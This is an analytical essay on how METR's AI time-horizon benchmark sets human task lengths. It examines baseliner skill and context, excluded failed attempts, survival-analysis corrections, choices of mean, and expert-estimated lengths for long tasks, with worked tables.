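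In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale thinks METR should have drawn a stronger conclusion from its own experiment. The blogger argues that most software development depends on context, so METR should replace its tasks with ones that need as much context as an ordinary programming job, and time people who already have that context. In the blogger's view, tasks that need little context make the comparison between people and AI fairer, but they also make the test less like real work.

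The criticism is reasonable if the aim is to learn about ordinary programming jobs. But insiders' times have a serious drawback as a measure of task length, because insiders vary widely in how well they know a project. Someone who joined six months ago will probably be slower than the person who designed it. Evaluators would have to find people with similar experience of each project, and few projects have many maintainers to choose from. Newcomers differ in skill, but they all start with no knowledge of the project.

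Some researchers already use an insider's time as their standard. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to write each pull request merged into the repository of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It told the models to assume that the engineer already knew the codebase and to add no time for learning it. The missing folder in Issue 1 is a five-minute task by that standard and an 81-minute task by METR's, so an hour of work in Epoch AI's study is not the same unit as an hour of METR's time horizon.

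## How much does skill matter among people who are equally new to a task?

Two people who have never seen a codebase can need very different amounts of time to change it. Kwa and colleagues describe an eight-hour task that involves making a Python program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. An engineer who writes such kernels for a living could save hours without knowing anything about this program. Someone who had never programmed a graphics processor would have to learn how during the task, even if they were excellent at Python. Two people with the same training may also work at different speeds.

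These are differences in skill, not context. METR's baseliners differ from ordinary employees in both.

### Opposite effects on task length

The baseliners' lack of context increases task lengths. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which reduces task lengths.

The table below uses invented multiples to show how the two effects combine. It assumes that newcomers need three times as long as people who work on the project, and that METR's baseliners are twice as fast as average engineers.

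| | Works on the project | New to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Average engineer | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Engineer as skilled as a METR baseliner | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

METR would record 90 minutes, although an average newcomer needs 180 minutes and an average employee on the project needs 60.

The direction of the error can change with the task. METR chose tasks that need little context, so being new to them may slow people down by much less than a factor of three. If a highly skilled newcomer needed only 1.5 times as long as an equally skilled insider, METR would record 45 minutes for a task that takes the insider 30 minutes and the average employee 60. That would be too long for the skilled insider and too short for the average employee, who also knows the project.

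In its January 2026 note, METR estimates that different conventions for human times, including the choice of skill level, could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR gives no figure for how much faster top engineers would be than its baseliners.

### How much do programmers differ?

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), which compared time-shared with offline programming but became famous for the differences it found between programmers. Cantara's wiki page *productivity factor is 5-10 fold among developers* gives the main results. The slowest programmer took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write a first version, and over 25 times as long to debug it. All the programmers were professionals, with seven years of experience on average, and the researchers found no relationship between experience and productivity.

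Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, calls the usually quoted ratio of 28:1 "both incorrect and misleading" and re-examines the question with a much larger set of working times.

The original study mixed differences in skill with other differences. Dickey points out in a 1981 letter, *Programmer variability*, that only 8 of the 12 programmers already knew JTS, one of the languages in the experiment, and that one person learned it to take part. One group had 4.6 times as much experience of time-sharing as the other. The researchers also pooled results from people who wrote in machine language with those from people who used ALGOL, a much higher-level language. Some of the slowest times may therefore reflect an unfamiliar or laborious tool, much as METR's outside baseliners lost time because they didn't know DVC.

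Construx's *Origins of 10X*, which defends the claim that programmers differ tenfold, accepts that pooling the languages was a flaw but maintains that large differences remain after correcting for it. That is plausible for the extremes, but they are a poor guide to how much two ordinary programmers differ.

Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports data from a study by Prechelt in which programmers used seven languages. Among those who used Java, the fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest took 63, a ratio of 17. But the 25th percentile was 7.25 hours and the 75th was 18.5, a ratio of only 2.55.

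Third Bit also concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, because the 90th percentile is 3.7 times the median. But these appear to be percentiles of working time, so the ratio shows how much longer slow programmers take than the median programmer. The other figures also show a wider spread at the slow end. The slowest programmer took 3.4 times as long as the one at the 75th percentile, while the fastest took about half as long as the one at the 25th.

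*Programmer Moneyball*, a Slashdot summary of an article from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a similar pattern. Much of the variation came from a few people who did very badly and from large day-to-day swings in the same person's productivity. Without these, the gap between top programmers and normal ones was fairly small. If this holds for METR's contractors, replacing them with excellent engineers would shorten task lengths by much less than the old ratios suggest.

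### How much do METR's baseliners differ?

METR estimated how much its baseliners' times varied, using tasks that more than one person had completed. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR approximated with the geometric mean. The times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of those logarithms is 0.78.

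With that spread, someone at the 75th percentile would take 2.9 times as long as someone at the 25th. This is close to the 2.55 in the Java data, so METR's screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. One possible reason is that METR recruits partly by years of experience, which may predict speed poorly. The 1968 study found no relationship between the two, although 12 people are too few to rule one out.

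The same spread can produce almost any ratio between the slowest and fastest times, depending on how many people attempt the task. The next table shows the typical fastest and slowest times for a task with a true length of 60 minutes, if METR's estimate is right and everyone succeeds.

| People timed | Fastest | Slowest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 minutes | 93 minutes | 2.4 |
| 3 | 31 minutes | 116 minutes | 3.7 |
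| 5 | 24 minutes | 149 minutes | 6.1 |
| 12 | 17 minutes | 214 minutes | 13 |
| 24 | 13 minutes | 274 minutes | 21 |

The people in the last row vary as much as those in the first, but there are more of them, so the group is more likely to include someone very fast and someone very slow. The 1968 study had 12 people. In a group of that size from METR's pool, a ratio of 13 between the slowest and fastest would be normal.

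Skill is only one cause of this spread, and luck is another. The same baseliner may guess the cause of a bug at the first attempt on one day, but lose half an hour to a misleading error message on another. Evaluators can separate skill from luck only if the same people attempt many of the same tasks, which shows who is consistently fast. METR's contractors made about four attempts each, which is too few to separate the two well.

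### METR's checks with the best and worst times

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list three checks on how much their results depend on the baseliners' ability. They repeated the analysis with:

- only the baseliners whose ability they were very confident in, by their own subjective judgement
- only the tasks with at least two baselines, using the best time for each
- the same tasks, using the worst time for each

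They describe their results as "largely robust" to these and other changes but give no separate figures for the three checks, which they ran on a slightly earlier version of the analysis with a somewhat different set of baselines.

The spread of baseline times roughly indicates how much task lengths would change if they were set by the best or worst time instead of the geometric mean. On a task with two successful attempts, the best time would typically be 36% shorter than the geometric mean, and the worst 55% longer. If every task length changed by these proportions, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would become 71 minutes with the best times and 171 with the worst. The trend must therefore be the robust result, because changing every task length by the same proportion does not change the doubling time.

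These checks are a weak test of what would happen if METR timed better engineers. The faster person on one task may be slower on the next, so choosing the best time for each task partly selects for luck. The checks also use only tasks with two baselines, which excludes many of the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest successful attempts. If skill matters most on long tasks, as Witkin argues, the checks leave out much of the evidence.

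If skill saved little time on short tasks and a great deal on long ones, baseliners' times should be further apart on the long ones. METR analyzed the spread in times and found no clear sign of this. That counts against Witkin's view for differences within METR's pool, but not decisively, because the analysis includes only successful attempts and so misses people who were so slow on a long task that they gave up. It also can't show how much faster a world-class specialist would be, because METR timed few such people, if any.

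### When stronger people do the harder tasks

The calculations so far assume that the people who attempt short tasks are similar in ability to those who attempt long ones. That may not be true, because METR's staff match people to tasks by hand.

Suppose ordinary baseliners would need 15 minutes for one task and four hours for another, but METR gives the longer task only to people who work twice as fast. METR would then record the longer task as two hours. An AI with an even chance of completing it would have a horizon of two hours instead of four, while an earlier AI with an even chance of completing the shorter task would still have a horizon of 15 minutes. The recorded progress between them would be three doublings instead of four. METR expects errors of this kind to have little effect on the overall doubling time, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

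Random assignment would not remove the problem completely. According to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners often fail more than half the time on the longer tasks. Only the times of people who succeed are counted, and those people are likely to be more skilled than the ones who fail.

Evaluators could correct for part of this by comparing people on the tasks they share. If one baseliner takes half as long as everyone else on several easy tasks, an evaluator could double that person's time on a hard task that nobody else completed. But this assumes the person's advantage is the same on hard tasks as on easy ones, which Witkin disputes.

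At the other end of the scale, the METR employees who did the SWAA tasks may be faster than the contractors. If so, the times recorded for the shortest tasks are also too short, and the earliest AI systems look weaker than they should. The effect is probably small, since even a very good engineer can't save much time choosing a shell script from four file names. METR thinks the trend would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

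### Skill as a pass mark

Everyone gets the same eight hours on RE-Bench, so stronger experts raise the pass mark instead of shortening the task. An AI then has to produce better work to get credit, which lowers its success rate and therefore its horizon. Stronger experts also lower the AI's horizon on HCAST, but by shortening the task.

A few pass marks can greatly change the measured horizon of a model near the top of the scale. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did very well. If stronger experts had set pass marks for those tasks that Opus 4.6 could not reach, its horizon would have fallen further, because failing a task lowers a model's horizon more than removing it does.

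### Comparing AI with the best expert

METR compares AI with a typical member of its pool, whether it uses geometric means or average scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with the best person who attempted each task. Its eight tasks are open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The benchmark tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments.

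Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant research before starting, but described the problem only in outline. The experts therefore knew the subject but were new to the task. This made them closer to METR's ideal of a prepared newcomer than many of METR's own baseliners were. They used the same coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

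At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main result is the "compute multiplier", which is the best expert's computing time divided by the computing time a model needs to reach a comparable score. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

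Comparing Opus 5.5 with the best expert is a harder test than comparing it with the typical expert, since Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between the people they recruited. It also favours the experts, because Opus 5.5's multiplier is an average over six runs per task, while the human standard is the best of two or more attempts. Part of the best expert's lead may be luck, and a different person may have been best on each task, so an employer could not hire this "best expert" in advance.

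A best-person standard also gets stricter as evaluators recruit more people. In the table of fastest and slowest times, the fastest of three people takes 31 minutes and the fastest of 24 takes 13, although the typical time is always 60. If Jaffe and Sherburn had asked all 24 experts to attempt every task, the best scores would probably have been higher and Opus 5.5's multiplier lower. Adding people to METR's pool would make its geometric means more precise but would not steadily raise or lower them.

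The multiplier can't be converted into a task length, because it measures computing time, not human working time. The clock runs only while the graphics processor is busy, so an expert can spend a day planning the next experiment without using any computing time, within an overall limit of 120 hours. METR, by contrast, counts planning time and pays a bonus for speed. The median expert in TasteVal worked for 67 hours, but that is how long they took to use up a fixed computing budget, not how long they needed to reach a set standard. A multiplier above 1 therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 has a horizon of 67 hours.

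## What should be done with failed attempts and differing times?

Skill affects both whether people finish a task and how long they take. METR's task lengths reflect only the effect on time, because METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.

Leaving out failed attempts hardly matters for the SWAA tasks, which last seconds and on which people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. On the longer tasks, it removes a large part of the evidence. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes but give two totals for the number of attempts. Their main text gives 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, for a success rate of 51%, while an appendix on HCAST gives about 460, for a rate of 62%. The totals probably differ because of different screening. METR left out between about 174 and 272 attempts.

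### Why METR drops failures

METR's first reason is practical. Ideally, each task would have a curve showing what share of people have finished after one hour, two hours and so on. An evaluator could then define the task's length as the time by which half of the people who tried it have finished, and people who failed would count like everyone else.

Such curves need many attempts per task, and METR has about three successes per task. Even with 20 attempts per task, the standard error around the middle of the curve would be 11 percentage points. Attempts on the longer suites lasted about four and a half hours on average, so 20 attempts at each of the 97 HCAST tasks would take about 8,800 hours. That is three and a half times all the human working time in the original study, and would cost $440,000 to $880,000 before bonuses.

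The second reason, which Rein also gives, is that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom or missing expertise. METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. METR also encouraged baseliners to abandon tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, because it wanted as many times from successful attempts as possible for its money.

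The pay scheme had the same effect. People earned hourly pay on any task, so only the bonuses made one task worth more than another, and people had more reason to leave a task the further behind they fell. Suppose the contractor on $80 an hour is three hours into a task that takes people two hours on average. The $160 speed bonus is almost certainly lost. If another three hours would give an even chance of the $80 success bonus, staying would add about $13 an hour to basic pay. A new two-hour task with an 80% chance of success would add $32 an hour, plus a chance of another speed bonus.

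METR is right to exclude some of these failures. Someone who has never programmed a graphics processor is not the prepared newcomer METR wants to time, so their failure is poor evidence of how long a prepared newcomer would need.

But METR does not make the same allowance for AI. When its staff sorted 32 failed runs by o1, they put 16 under "premature task abandonment", meaning that the model stopped midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. These runs lower o1's horizon, but METR drops a person's attempt from the data if it fails in the same way. This difference is defensible when a person who could have finished leaves for better-paid work, but it is harder to defend when a person submits a wrong answer believing it is right.

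### Why the recorded times are too short

Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes task lengths too short, especially for long tasks. For example, suppose a task has four plausible answers, and people guess after ten minutes because finding the right one would take hours. One in four guesses correctly, and METR records the task as taking ten minutes. An AI that also guesses will fail three times in four, so it will appear bad at ten-minute tasks.

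A time limit has a similar effect even if nobody guesses or gets bored. METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The table below assumes that everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours, and that their times vary as much as METR's baseline times do (the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.78). The "true length" is the geometric mean of the times everyone would take if they could continue until they finished.

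| True length | Share who finish within 8 hours | Length recorded from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 59 minutes |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4 hours 18 minutes |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5 hours 13 minutes |

The time limit excludes the slowest people, which on the longest tasks means most of them. As a result, a 16-hour task is recorded as only about 22% longer than an eight-hour one, and an AI whose horizon doubled from eight hours to 16 would show only that much improvement. This is why Kwa and colleagues think they may be underestimating both the horizons and the pace of progress.

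The table can't be used to correct METR's data. METR has tasks rated at well over eight hours, and many of its baseliners gave up long before the limit, so the bias in its data could start on shorter tasks than the table suggests.

Random variation between people has the opposite effect on the longest tasks. A task can rank among the longest in the suite partly because the people who completed it happened to be slow. METR's March 2026 analysis therefore concludes that the lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Averaging more successful times would reduce this error. Given the spread in the table, a single successful time has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the true length, while the geometric mean of four has the same chance of being within a factor of about 1.6. It is unclear which of the two errors is larger, and they may not cancel out on any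 particular task.

### Counting a failure as a lower limit

A censored attempt still shows that the person needed longer than the time spent. Statisticians developed survival analysis to use such information. In a medical trial, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and leaving them out would make the treatment look worse than it is.

Suppose three people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 4 hours, and the third stops after 6 hours without succeeding. The successful times average 3 hours, but that average leaves out the third person, who worked twice that long.

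The simplest survival model assumes a constant success rate, so that someone who is still working is as likely to finish in the next minute as in any other. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of still being unfinished after t hours is e^(−λt), and the probability density for finishing at time t is λe^(−λt). The likelihood of the three results together is

λe^(−2λ) × λe^(−4λ) × e^(−6λ) = λ²e^(−12λ)

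This is largest when λ = 2/12, or one success for every six hours of work. The estimated average is therefore 6 hours, twice the average of the successes. In general, the estimate is everyone's total time, including time spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Here that is (2 + 4 + 6) / 2 = 6 hours.

A constant success rate is unrealistic for this kind of work. It implies that about one person in 36 would finish a six-hour task in the first ten minutes, when most people would still be reading the instructions. It also implies that times vary more than METR's do, with 64% of them within a factor of three of the geometric mean, compared with about 80% for METR's baseline attempts.

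A log-normal model suits the data better. METR found that it fits the successful times reasonably well. In this model, the chance of finishing in the next few minutes starts near zero and rises as people come to understand the task. It eventually falls, because the people still working are increasingly those who find the task hard.

In the example, with the spread kept at 0.78, the estimate is the geometric mean that makes the three results most likely. The two successes alone would put it at 2.8 hours, but then only 17% of people would need more than six hours, which makes the third result rather surprising. A higher geometric mean makes that result more likely and the two successes less likely, and the best compromise is 4.3 hours.

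Here are the possible lengths for this one task:

| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes (METR's rule) | 2.8 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of successes | 3 hours |
| Log-normal model, geometric mean | 4.3 hours |
| Log-normal model, arithmetic mean | 5.9 hours |
| Constant success rate, arithmetic mean | 6 hours |

The two survival models give almost the same task length when they use the same kind of average. Counting the failed attempt increases the length from 2.8 to 4.3 hours, and most of the remaining difference comes from switching to an arithmetic mean.

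The log-normal estimate is probably a little low, because the spread of 0.78 comes only from successful attempts and so omits many of the slowest people. A spread of 1 would give an estimate of 4.6 hours.

Across METR's whole suite, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

### When people quit because they are stuck

These methods assume that people who stop are otherwise like those still working at that point. A time limit satisfies this assumption because it stops everyone at the same time. An interruption also satisfies it. If the third person in the example had to leave after half an hour, the log-normal estimate would be 2.87 hours instead of 2.83, a difference of about two minutes. Survival analysis gives such attempts almost no weight, so interruptions are not a good reason to avoid it.

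The assumption fails when people quit because they are stuck. Suppose the third person would have needed 12 hours but realises after one hour that they are stuck, and leaves. The geometric mean of 2, 4 and 12 hours is 4.6 hours, but the log-normal model gives 3.0 because its only data on the third person is a failure at one hour. The sooner people recognise that they are stuck, the less their failures raise the estimated task length. METR's bonuses rewarded people for recognising this early, so survival analysis would probably remove only part of the bias from these attempts.

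Counting a failed attempt by someone who lacks the necessary expertise causes an error in the other direction. If the person who failed after six hours had never used the programming language, that attempt should not count. METR's 2.8 hours would then be the better estimate for a prepared newcomer, and 4.3 hours would be too long.

Some people might never finish a task, but the log-normal model assumes that everyone eventually succeeds. If someone stops at six hours, we can't tell whether they needed one more hour or an idea they would never have had. If a third of suitable people would never find the solution, no average completion time describes the whole group.

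The median avoids some of these difficulties. In the original example, the third person needed more than six hours, so the median is 4 hours no matter how much longer that person would have taken, or whether they would ever have finished. But if more than half the attempts fail, the median is longer than any recorded successful time, and METR's longest tasks often have failure rates that high.

The right treatment therefore depends on why each person stopped. METR has screen and audio recordings of the attempts, so reviewers could exclude people who lacked the expertise, treat interrupted attempts as censored, and look separately at people who got stuck. This would require much judgement, since METR's own reviewers could not always tell why people gave up. In its March 2026 analysis, METR lists accounting for failures among the reasonable changes it had not been able to make.

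### Geometric or arithmetic mean?

Even when everyone succeeds, evaluators have to combine different times into one task length. Suppose three baseliners finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The arithmetic mean is about 3.7 hours, and the geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, is about 2.5 hours. If the slowest person had taken 16 hours instead of 8, the arithmetic mean would have risen by 73%, to 6.3 hours, and the geometric mean by 26%, to 3.2 hours.

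A manager who plans to give many such tasks to people from this group should allow the arithmetic mean, 3.7 hours, for each, because total labour is the number of tasks multiplied by that mean. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs. When times are log-normal, it estimates the median, the time within which half of people finish.

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI performance better, which they attribute to the times being roughly log-normally distributed. That is a good reason to use it for rating difficulty, but it is less relevant to estimating how much paid work an AI could replace.

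According to METR's January 2026 note, arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than geometric means. This agrees with the spread of 0.78, which implies that the arithmetic mean of three or four times exceeds their geometric mean by 22% to 26% on average. The gap grows with the number of baseliners, because a larger group is more likely to include a very slow person, and it would reach about 36% with a great many baseliners.

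When a task has only one success, its arithmetic and geometric means both equal the single recorded time. METR has the fewest successes on its longest tasks, so using arithmetic means would lengthen those tasks less than the shorter HCAST tasks. Progress at the top of the scale would then look slightly slower.

### Do successful-only times flatter people?

The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR does underestimate them. If all the baseliners had been able to continue until they finished, the weaker ones would presumably have taken longer than those who succeeded. METR's times therefore describe the better baseliners on each task, who may be different people from task to task. The average baseliner would be slower, so an AI's horizon measured in the average baseliner's working time would be longer than METR reports.

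The critic also objects to judging AI against a fixed 50% success rate, since people do not reach that rate on long tasks either. By METR's method, the baseliners have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because they had incentives to quit. The critic proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. This measure takes human failures into account, but the task lengths still come only from successful attempts.

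METR accepts in its January note that survival analysis would produce longer task lengths, but says it left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, such as a lack of motivation to finish. If bonuses persuade half the baseliners to leave a task they could have finished, a 50% success rate reflects the bonuses as much as the baseliners' ability.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this can affect the critic's measure. The model's success rate falls with task length at almost the same rate as the baseliners', so the two curves are nearly parallel and a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way. The title of another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, refers to a result equal to about 845,000 years. The critic replied that Claude had basically caught up with METR's poorly motivated baseliners, which did not make it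 better than properly motivated engineers. If such engineers did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes.

METR's reply is therefore a convincing argument against measuring human ability by the baseliners' success rate, but a weaker defence of leaving failed attempts out of task lengths. A qualified person who gives up out of boredom after six hours may well have been able to do the task, but six hours were still not enough for them to finish it. METR's rule discards that attempt and may rate the task at less than three hours.

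## What happens when nobody was timed?

METR's rule works only if at least one person completes the task. When nobody does, or when METR does not trust the successes it has, someone has to estimate how long the task would take, and that estimate becomes the task length. According to METR (2026), its model uses one length for each of the roughly 230 tasks in the current suite, either measured or estimated.

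An estimated time may be based partly on a real attempt. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task in the original suite at least once, to confirm that it could be done from the instructions. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions from the baseliners, so METR did not count their attempts as baselines, but it could still use some of their times to guide its estimates.

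### How METR makes an estimate

Kwa and colleagues based their estimates partly on the length of quality-assurance (QA) runs and the measured times of similar tasks. The current description of the method on METR's time-horizon page also mentions estimates by human experts.

In a QA run, someone works through a task to check that it functions. The time this takes could underestimate or overestimate the task's length. A tester who works at METR may know the software environment, or even the intended solution, and finish sooner than a newcomer would. But a tester may also take longer, because there is no bonus for speed and they may stop to write down faults in the instructions.

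Times from similar tasks are a natural guide because METR builds many of its tasks in families. One HCAST family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. Suppose METR had timed people making a 3×3 puzzle but not a 5×5 one. The larger grid has 25 squares instead of 9, which suggests it would take almost three times as long. But each word also has to fit with more crossing words, so the true ratio could be much higher.

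Tasks that look nearly identical can take people different amounts of time. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped telling people which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. An estimator who assumed the new version would take as long as the old one would have rated it at less than half its measured length. Some of the difference could be luck, since two baseliners often differ this much on a single task.

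OpenAI's o1, by contrast, did better on the scrambled version, succeeding in 50% of its runs compared with 34% on the original. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the document used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact words in the question, failed to find them, and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. A researcher who estimated human time from how hard the task looked for an AI would have given the scrambled version a shorter time, even though people needed longer for it.

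Estimates based on similar tasks can also inherit the bias that comes from counting only successful attempts. If an eight-hour limit cuts off slow baseliners, METR may record a 16-hour task as taking 5 hours and 13 minutes. A researcher who correctly judges that another task takes twice as much work would then estimate about ten and a half hours, when the true length is 32 hours.

An expert who estimates a time directly can avoid this problem, but METR wants the working time of a prepared newcomer, so the expert has to imagine not knowing things that now seem obvious. Someone who can see the solution may count only the time needed to carry it out and forget the wrong turns a newcomer would take before finding it.

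METR sometimes uses an expert's estimate even when someone has completed the task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses expert estimates when it could not obtain measured times or considered them invalid, for example because too few people succeeded. This is sensible when the only success looks like a fluke. If one person guesses the right answer after ten minutes and three others give up after several hours, an expert's estimate of six hours is probably closer to the truth than the recorded ten minutes.

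### Why estimates collect at the long end

In the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used estimated times for 21 of the 169 tasks they counted, or 12%. All 21 were in HCAST, where they made up more than a fifth of the tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of 228 tasks have estimated times by Nguyen and Fithian's count, or about 66. The number of estimated times has roughly tripled, while the suite has grown by about a third.

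Some of this increase may come from a stricter rule. Kwa and colleagues describe using estimates for tasks with no successful baseline, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's figure also includes tasks that had some successful baselines, though too few in METR's judgment. But the newer suite also has more long tasks, which are the hardest to time.

The next table shows how quickly measured times become scarce as tasks get longer. It assumes that four people attempt each task, that everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours, and that their times vary as much as METR's baseline times do.

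| True length | Chance that nobody finishes | Chance that at most one person finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.1% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 86% | 99% |

The middle column shows how often METR would need an estimate if it accepted a single success, and the last column shows how often it would need an estimate if it required two successes. Requiring the second success makes little difference for four-hour tasks but almost doubles the share of 16-hour tasks that need an estimate.

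These are best-case figures, because METR's baseliners often gave up long before eight hours. METR could raise the limit, but it would then have to pay several people for several days' work on each task.

The January 2026 note on the method's limitations credits METR researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR consistently rates these tasks as too long or too short, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. According to the note, the estimates are otherwise statistically acceptable, since random errors hardly change the results.

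Much now depends on these untimed tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times than shorter ones do. The suite she describes had 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

Those results contributed to the model's estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the figure literally. The interval is wide because the suite has few long tasks and the model can do most of them. The interval does not account for errors in the task lengths. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones, the confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider.

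Replacing every estimate on the long tasks with a measured time would not necessarily make the scale more accurate. Under an eight-hour limit, the measured time for a 16-hour task will be too short, but an expert's estimate can exceed eight hours. A careful estimate of 14 hours would be better than a measured time of five hours, although nobody could tell from the data whether the estimate was careful.

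### The tasks METR added in November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 extends the scale to tasks on which people are even harder to time. The new tasks have much longer estimated human times than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The update also adds more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in the update's full title, which describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

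Newsroom America also says the method rates each task by how long human testers took to finish it, but even before the update, 29% of the task lengths in Time Horizon 1.1 were expert estimates. A task's position at 100 hours on the new graph doesn't necessarily mean that a person spent 100 hours on it.

Estimators have few measured times to compare very long tasks with, since most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. Suppose an estimator works up from familiar eight-hour tasks to a 128-hour task in four doublings, and each time judges a task that is really twice as long to be only 1.6 times as long. The final estimate would be 52 hours instead of 128. A 20% error at each step would be hard to notice, but the four errors compound to an underestimate by a factor of almost two and a half.

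Open-ended tasks raise a different problem, because it may be unclear when a person has finished. In one of the new tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. A person could spend an afternoon or several months on such a design, depending on how good it has to be. Anyone estimating the task's length would first have to choose a standard of quality, and two estimators with different standards could give different times and both be right.

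METR can compare models with people on some of these tasks without using a task length. In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That result is about the quality of the scores, so it holds whether the scoring takes a person ten minutes or an hour. But it can't be used to calculate a time horizon, which requires a length for each task.

Cotra had foreseen some of these difficulties in March. She thought the best models would have time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year, and she expected METR to struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure them. She also wondered whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that take weeks.

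Cotra argues that longer software projects are easier to divide among people. Debugging one failing test is a job for one person. Writing a simple browser game is easier to split up, but the parts keep affecting each other, so one person working for a day is probably still fastest. On a month-long project, a team can write a design document and give the checkout page to one person and the inventory panel to another. She suspects that most software projects of many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

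Few people have done such projects alone, so an experienced engineer who estimates the time may have to start from how long a team took and convert that into the working time of one newcomer. Four people who finish in a month have worked for about four months between them. The engineer can't tell from this whether one person would need less time, because there would be nobody to coordinate with, or more, because one person would have to learn everything.

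Cunningham has proposed using the calendar time a large team would need, which he and Cotra think may be a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty. An estimator could base this figure on real projects, but its unit would differ from the rest of METR's scale, where an hour means an hour of one person's work.

Some of the most impressive examples of long AI tasks also rest on estimated times. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer). She writes that such projects would take a person many weeks or months. This is plausible, and we don't need an exact figure to conclude that the agents did a great deal of work. But "many weeks or months" is too wide a range to give a useful horizon.

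### What the SWE-bench Verified annotators estimated

SWE-bench Verified is a rare case where estimates can be compared with measured times. Its tasks are real issues from open-source projects such as Django, a tool for building websites. Contractors sorted the issues into four groups by how long they expected a solution to take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Their estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase.

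To calculate horizons from these ratings, Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single number, the geometric mean of its two ends. An issue rated at one to four hours became a two-hour task, because √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes. For the highest group they chose an upper limit of 16 hours, which gave a length of eight hours, but that group had only three issues.

They then had outside baseliners attempt six of the issues. The results were very different for easy and hard ones:

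| Annotators' range | Length METR assigned | Issues timed | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0 | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | 0 | none |

The four easy issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Only one was within the annotators' range, and two took long enough to belong in the one-to-four-hour group. On average, the easy issues took more than eight times as long as METR had assumed, while the hard ones took only 10% longer.

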